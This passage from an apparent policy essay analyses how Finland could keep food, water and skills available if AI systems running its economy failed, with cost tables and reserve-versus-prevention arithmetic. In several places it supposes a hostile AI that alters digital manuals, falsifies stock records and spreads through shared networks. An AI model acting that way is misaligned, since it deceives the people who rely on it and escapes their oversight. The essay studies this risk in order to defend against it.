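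A larger danger is that nobody learns the necessary skills at all. A doctor who becomes careless after three months with AI can probably recover with practice, but a country with no trained millers would have to relearn milling from books. Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall even before AI can do a job, because neither firms nor students want to pay for training that may soon be worthless.

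### Why skilled people cannot be stored like grain

A silo can hold wheat for several years, and the state can refill it within months. But skills fade without use, and the people who have them change jobs, move abroad and retire. If 1,000 people could run a mill by hand and 3% left each year without being replaced, about 740 would remain after ten years and 400 after thirty, and those who remained would be older and out of practice.

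A country can still maintain a skill like a turnover stock if new people learn it as others leave. To keep *N* trained people who each serve *L* years, it has to train *N*/*L* people a year. A crew of 10,000 serving ten years each would need 1,000 recruits a year.

*Drills* are the cheapest of the three main ways to keep them in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", which organisations could use to check whether employees depend too heavily on AI. A yearly drill can expose faulty equipment, but it is probably too infrequent to maintain a difficult skill.

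*Reserve duty* would call up trained people for several days a year. Finland already does this with its military reservists, and Sweden revived civilian conscription in 2024, starting with rescue services and electricity supply. Retired millers and electricians could serve as instructors, but only for the next decade or two.

*Regular manual operation* makes practice part of the job. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because heavy use of autopilots could weaken their skills. A mill could similarly run one shift a week without its AI system.

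A simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) suggests that frequent practice without AI does much to preserve human skill. On a scale from 0 to 1, skill settled at 0.127 with highly capable AI that never failed, and at 0.346 when AI was unavailable a quarter of the time. The model assumes that people learn by doing the work themselves, so it was bound to show that practice helps. A quarter of working time is also far more than any drill programme would take up. Ten days of drills a year would take up about 4.5%.

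The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that making people work without AI reduces the benefit of having it. Companies therefore have little reason to do so voluntarily, and the state would probably have to pay for the lost output or require the practice by law.

A small country would need only a few thousand people who understood mills, pumps, generators and farm machinery, since they could direct many more who had never done the work. Simple production could restart quickly, while refineries, chip factories and insulin plants might take years or never restart. In the hostile case, people also could not trust digital manuals, because the system could have altered them.

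### Premise 4: other countries can help, or are not needed

Emergency planners usually prepare for a crisis in one country or region. Finland's war scenario, for example, assumes help from the EU and neighbouring countries. In the annual review, a planning manager at the National Emergency Supply Agency also wants more cooperation with countries such as Sweden and Estonia to save money. Relying on neighbours is sensible in a war or after a failed harvest, when a neighbour can usually spare something.

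It works less well if the neighbours lose the same AI systems on the same day. A few companies supply the most capable AI models, and many products sold under other names run on them. Two countries could also buy from competing AI companies that rent the same data centres. The failure would resemble the Coop case, but across borders.

The amount of grain each unaffected person has to give up grows quickly with the number of people affected. If a share *f* of a region's people have lost all their food and each need 320 kg of grain for a year, each unaffected person has to give up 320 × *f* / (1 − *f*) kg.

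| Share of the region's people who need full support | Grain that each unaffected person must supply |
|---|---|
| 1.2% (Finland alone, within the EU) | 4 kg |
| 10% | 36 kg |
| 25% | 107 kg |
| 50% | 320 kg |
| 80% | 1,280 kg |

The EU could easily feed Finland, but feeding half of its own population this way would require drastic cuts elsewhere, and the EU would also have to find the ships and lorries.

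But countries are unlikely to be equally dependent on AI. Some adopt technology later, some deliberately use domestic systems, and many poorer countries still do much of their farming and trading by hand. These countries could send people as well as food. A few hundred millers who still worked manually might do more to restart a neighbour's production than a shipload of wheat. Kulveit and colleagues would expect such differences to shrink, since competition pushes every country towards AI. Governments could preserve some of these differences by agreeing not to rely on the same suppliers as their neighbours for food logistics or power.

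Finland could manage a short outage alone. If the outage were permanent, it might grow enough grain for a plain diet if farmers kept the land in use, but it would need outside help with medicines before its last insulin expired. If a hostile system spread through shared networks, it might be sensible for countries to cut the data links between them. Ships could still carry food, but crews and ports would have to arrange the trade by radio and on paper.

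### Premise 5: somebody maintained the reserve

Finland has kept its reserves for decades, whereas Sweden gave up its own. If a government had a 2% chance of closing its reserve each year, the reserve would have a 55% chance of lasting thirty years.

A smoothly running AI economy could make a state more likely to close its reserves. Kulveit and colleagues expect strong growth and apparent prosperity to hide people's loss of economic influence. Voters who had never seen an empty shelf might consider a hand-operated mill obsolete. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less financial reason to protect its citizens.

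On the other hand, a richer country could pay for the reserve more easily. Finland's stockpile fee comes mainly from electricity, which data centres use heavily, so the fee could bring in more money unless parliament exempted data centres. People also keep paying for fire brigades in towns where fires are rare. Cost alone would probably not end the reserve, but a government looking for savings might stop the drills first because nobody would notice.

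It is less clear who would look after the goods. Finland and Sweden both rely on companies to rotate their stocks. In the annual review, the outgoing chair of the Finnish agency's board calls working companies and markets "absolutely essential" even in exceptional circumstances. AI systems that ran those companies would also run the reserves, without any government having decided that they should.

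AI might usually manage a grain reserve better than people. It could detect a warm patch in a silo sooner and sell wheat at a better price. But after twenty years of AI management, perhaps nobody outside the system would know whether the grain existed. People would therefore have to count and sample the stock themselves, with their own instruments, and keep the results on paper. If the AI were hostile, these checks might be the only reliable record.

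### What a purpose-built reserve would add

A country that took this risk seriously would not mainly need more grain. It would add the things that let people use what it already stores:

- *Manuals:* printed instructions, wiring diagrams and stock lists at each site, tested on someone who has never done the job.
- *Spare parts:* bearings, belts, relays, pumps and transformers, in a few standard types that fit many machines.
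- *Machinery that runs without AI:* mills with manual controls, generators, hand pumps, radios, and tractors that start without contacting a server.
- *Trained crews:* people with written assignments who practise at the site where they would work.

The most useful sites are those that many others depend on, such as fuel depots, waterworks, grain stores, mills and some dairies. No published price exists for such a reserve, so the table gives a rough estimate for 500 sites in Finland with 20 people each. All the unit costs are assumptions. The yearly column includes replacing worn-out equipment.

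| Item | Assumption | To set up | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual controls and generators | €400,000 per site, 20-year life, 3% upkeep | €200m | €16m |
| Spare parts | €100,000 per site, new set every ten years | €50m | €5m |
| Manuals, lists and radios | €20,000 per site, renewed every five years | €10m | €2m |
| Crews | 10,000 people, ten days a year at €300 a day | – | €30m |
| One day a year without AI | €20,000 of lost output per site | – | €10m |
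| Total | | €260m | €63m |

The yearly cost is about €11 per resident, or more than a quarter of the emergency supply agency's total revenue in 2022. The real cost could easily be half or triple this estimate. Crews are the largest expense and the easiest to cut.

Topping up the state stock to a full year on grain alone would cost an extra €320 million or so. Storing the added grain, at an assumed €40 a tonne, would cost nearly €60 million a year, about as much as everything in the table. Without crews, the country could turn very little of that grain into flour.

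Even the full package would leave out the refinery, medicine production and most of the power grid. Its purpose would be to keep people fed, supplied with water and partly warm while engineers tried to restore the rest.

### The case for preventing the failure instead

The same money could instead go to prevention, to reduce the chance that the economy fails. Let *p* be the yearly probability of failure and *L* the harm it would do. A reserve that averts a share *s* of the harm is worth *p* × *L* × *s* a year. Prevention that cuts the probability by a share *v* is worth *p* × *L* × *v*. Both values contain the same unknown *p* and *L*, so the option with the larger share is better. If €63 million a year could avert 20% of the harm or cut the probability by 30%, prevention would be better.

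Whether to spend anything still depends on the probability of failure. If the reserve would avert €20 billion of harm, it would pay for itself if the yearly chance of failure were above about 0.3%, or once in 320 years. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance.

Preventing a failure avoids the deaths and disorder that even a good reserve would allow, and it helps with medicines and electricity, which the reserve hardly covers. Some preventive measures are also cheap. Companies can try an update in one region before installing it everywhere, keep an earlier version ready, and divide critical work between unrelated suppliers. Regulators can keep safety controls out of the AI system's reach.

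Finland has much less influence over failures that begin abroad. It could pay for research on safer AI, but €63 million a year would probably change little at the large foreign developers. For these failures, *v* might be close to zero, while *s* depends mostly on what Finland does at home. A country with its own leading AI companies might reasonably put more into prevention. But prevention can fail without warning, and a country that had spent everything on it would then have no other protection.

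A mill that runs one shift a week by hand keeps its staff in practice and finds faults in its backup equipment. It can also disconnect its AI system at the first sign of trouble, before a local fault becomes a national one. Running a weekly manual shift at 500 sites would cost far more than the single day in the table, so the state would have to begin with the few dozen depots, mills and waterworks that the other sites could not operate without.
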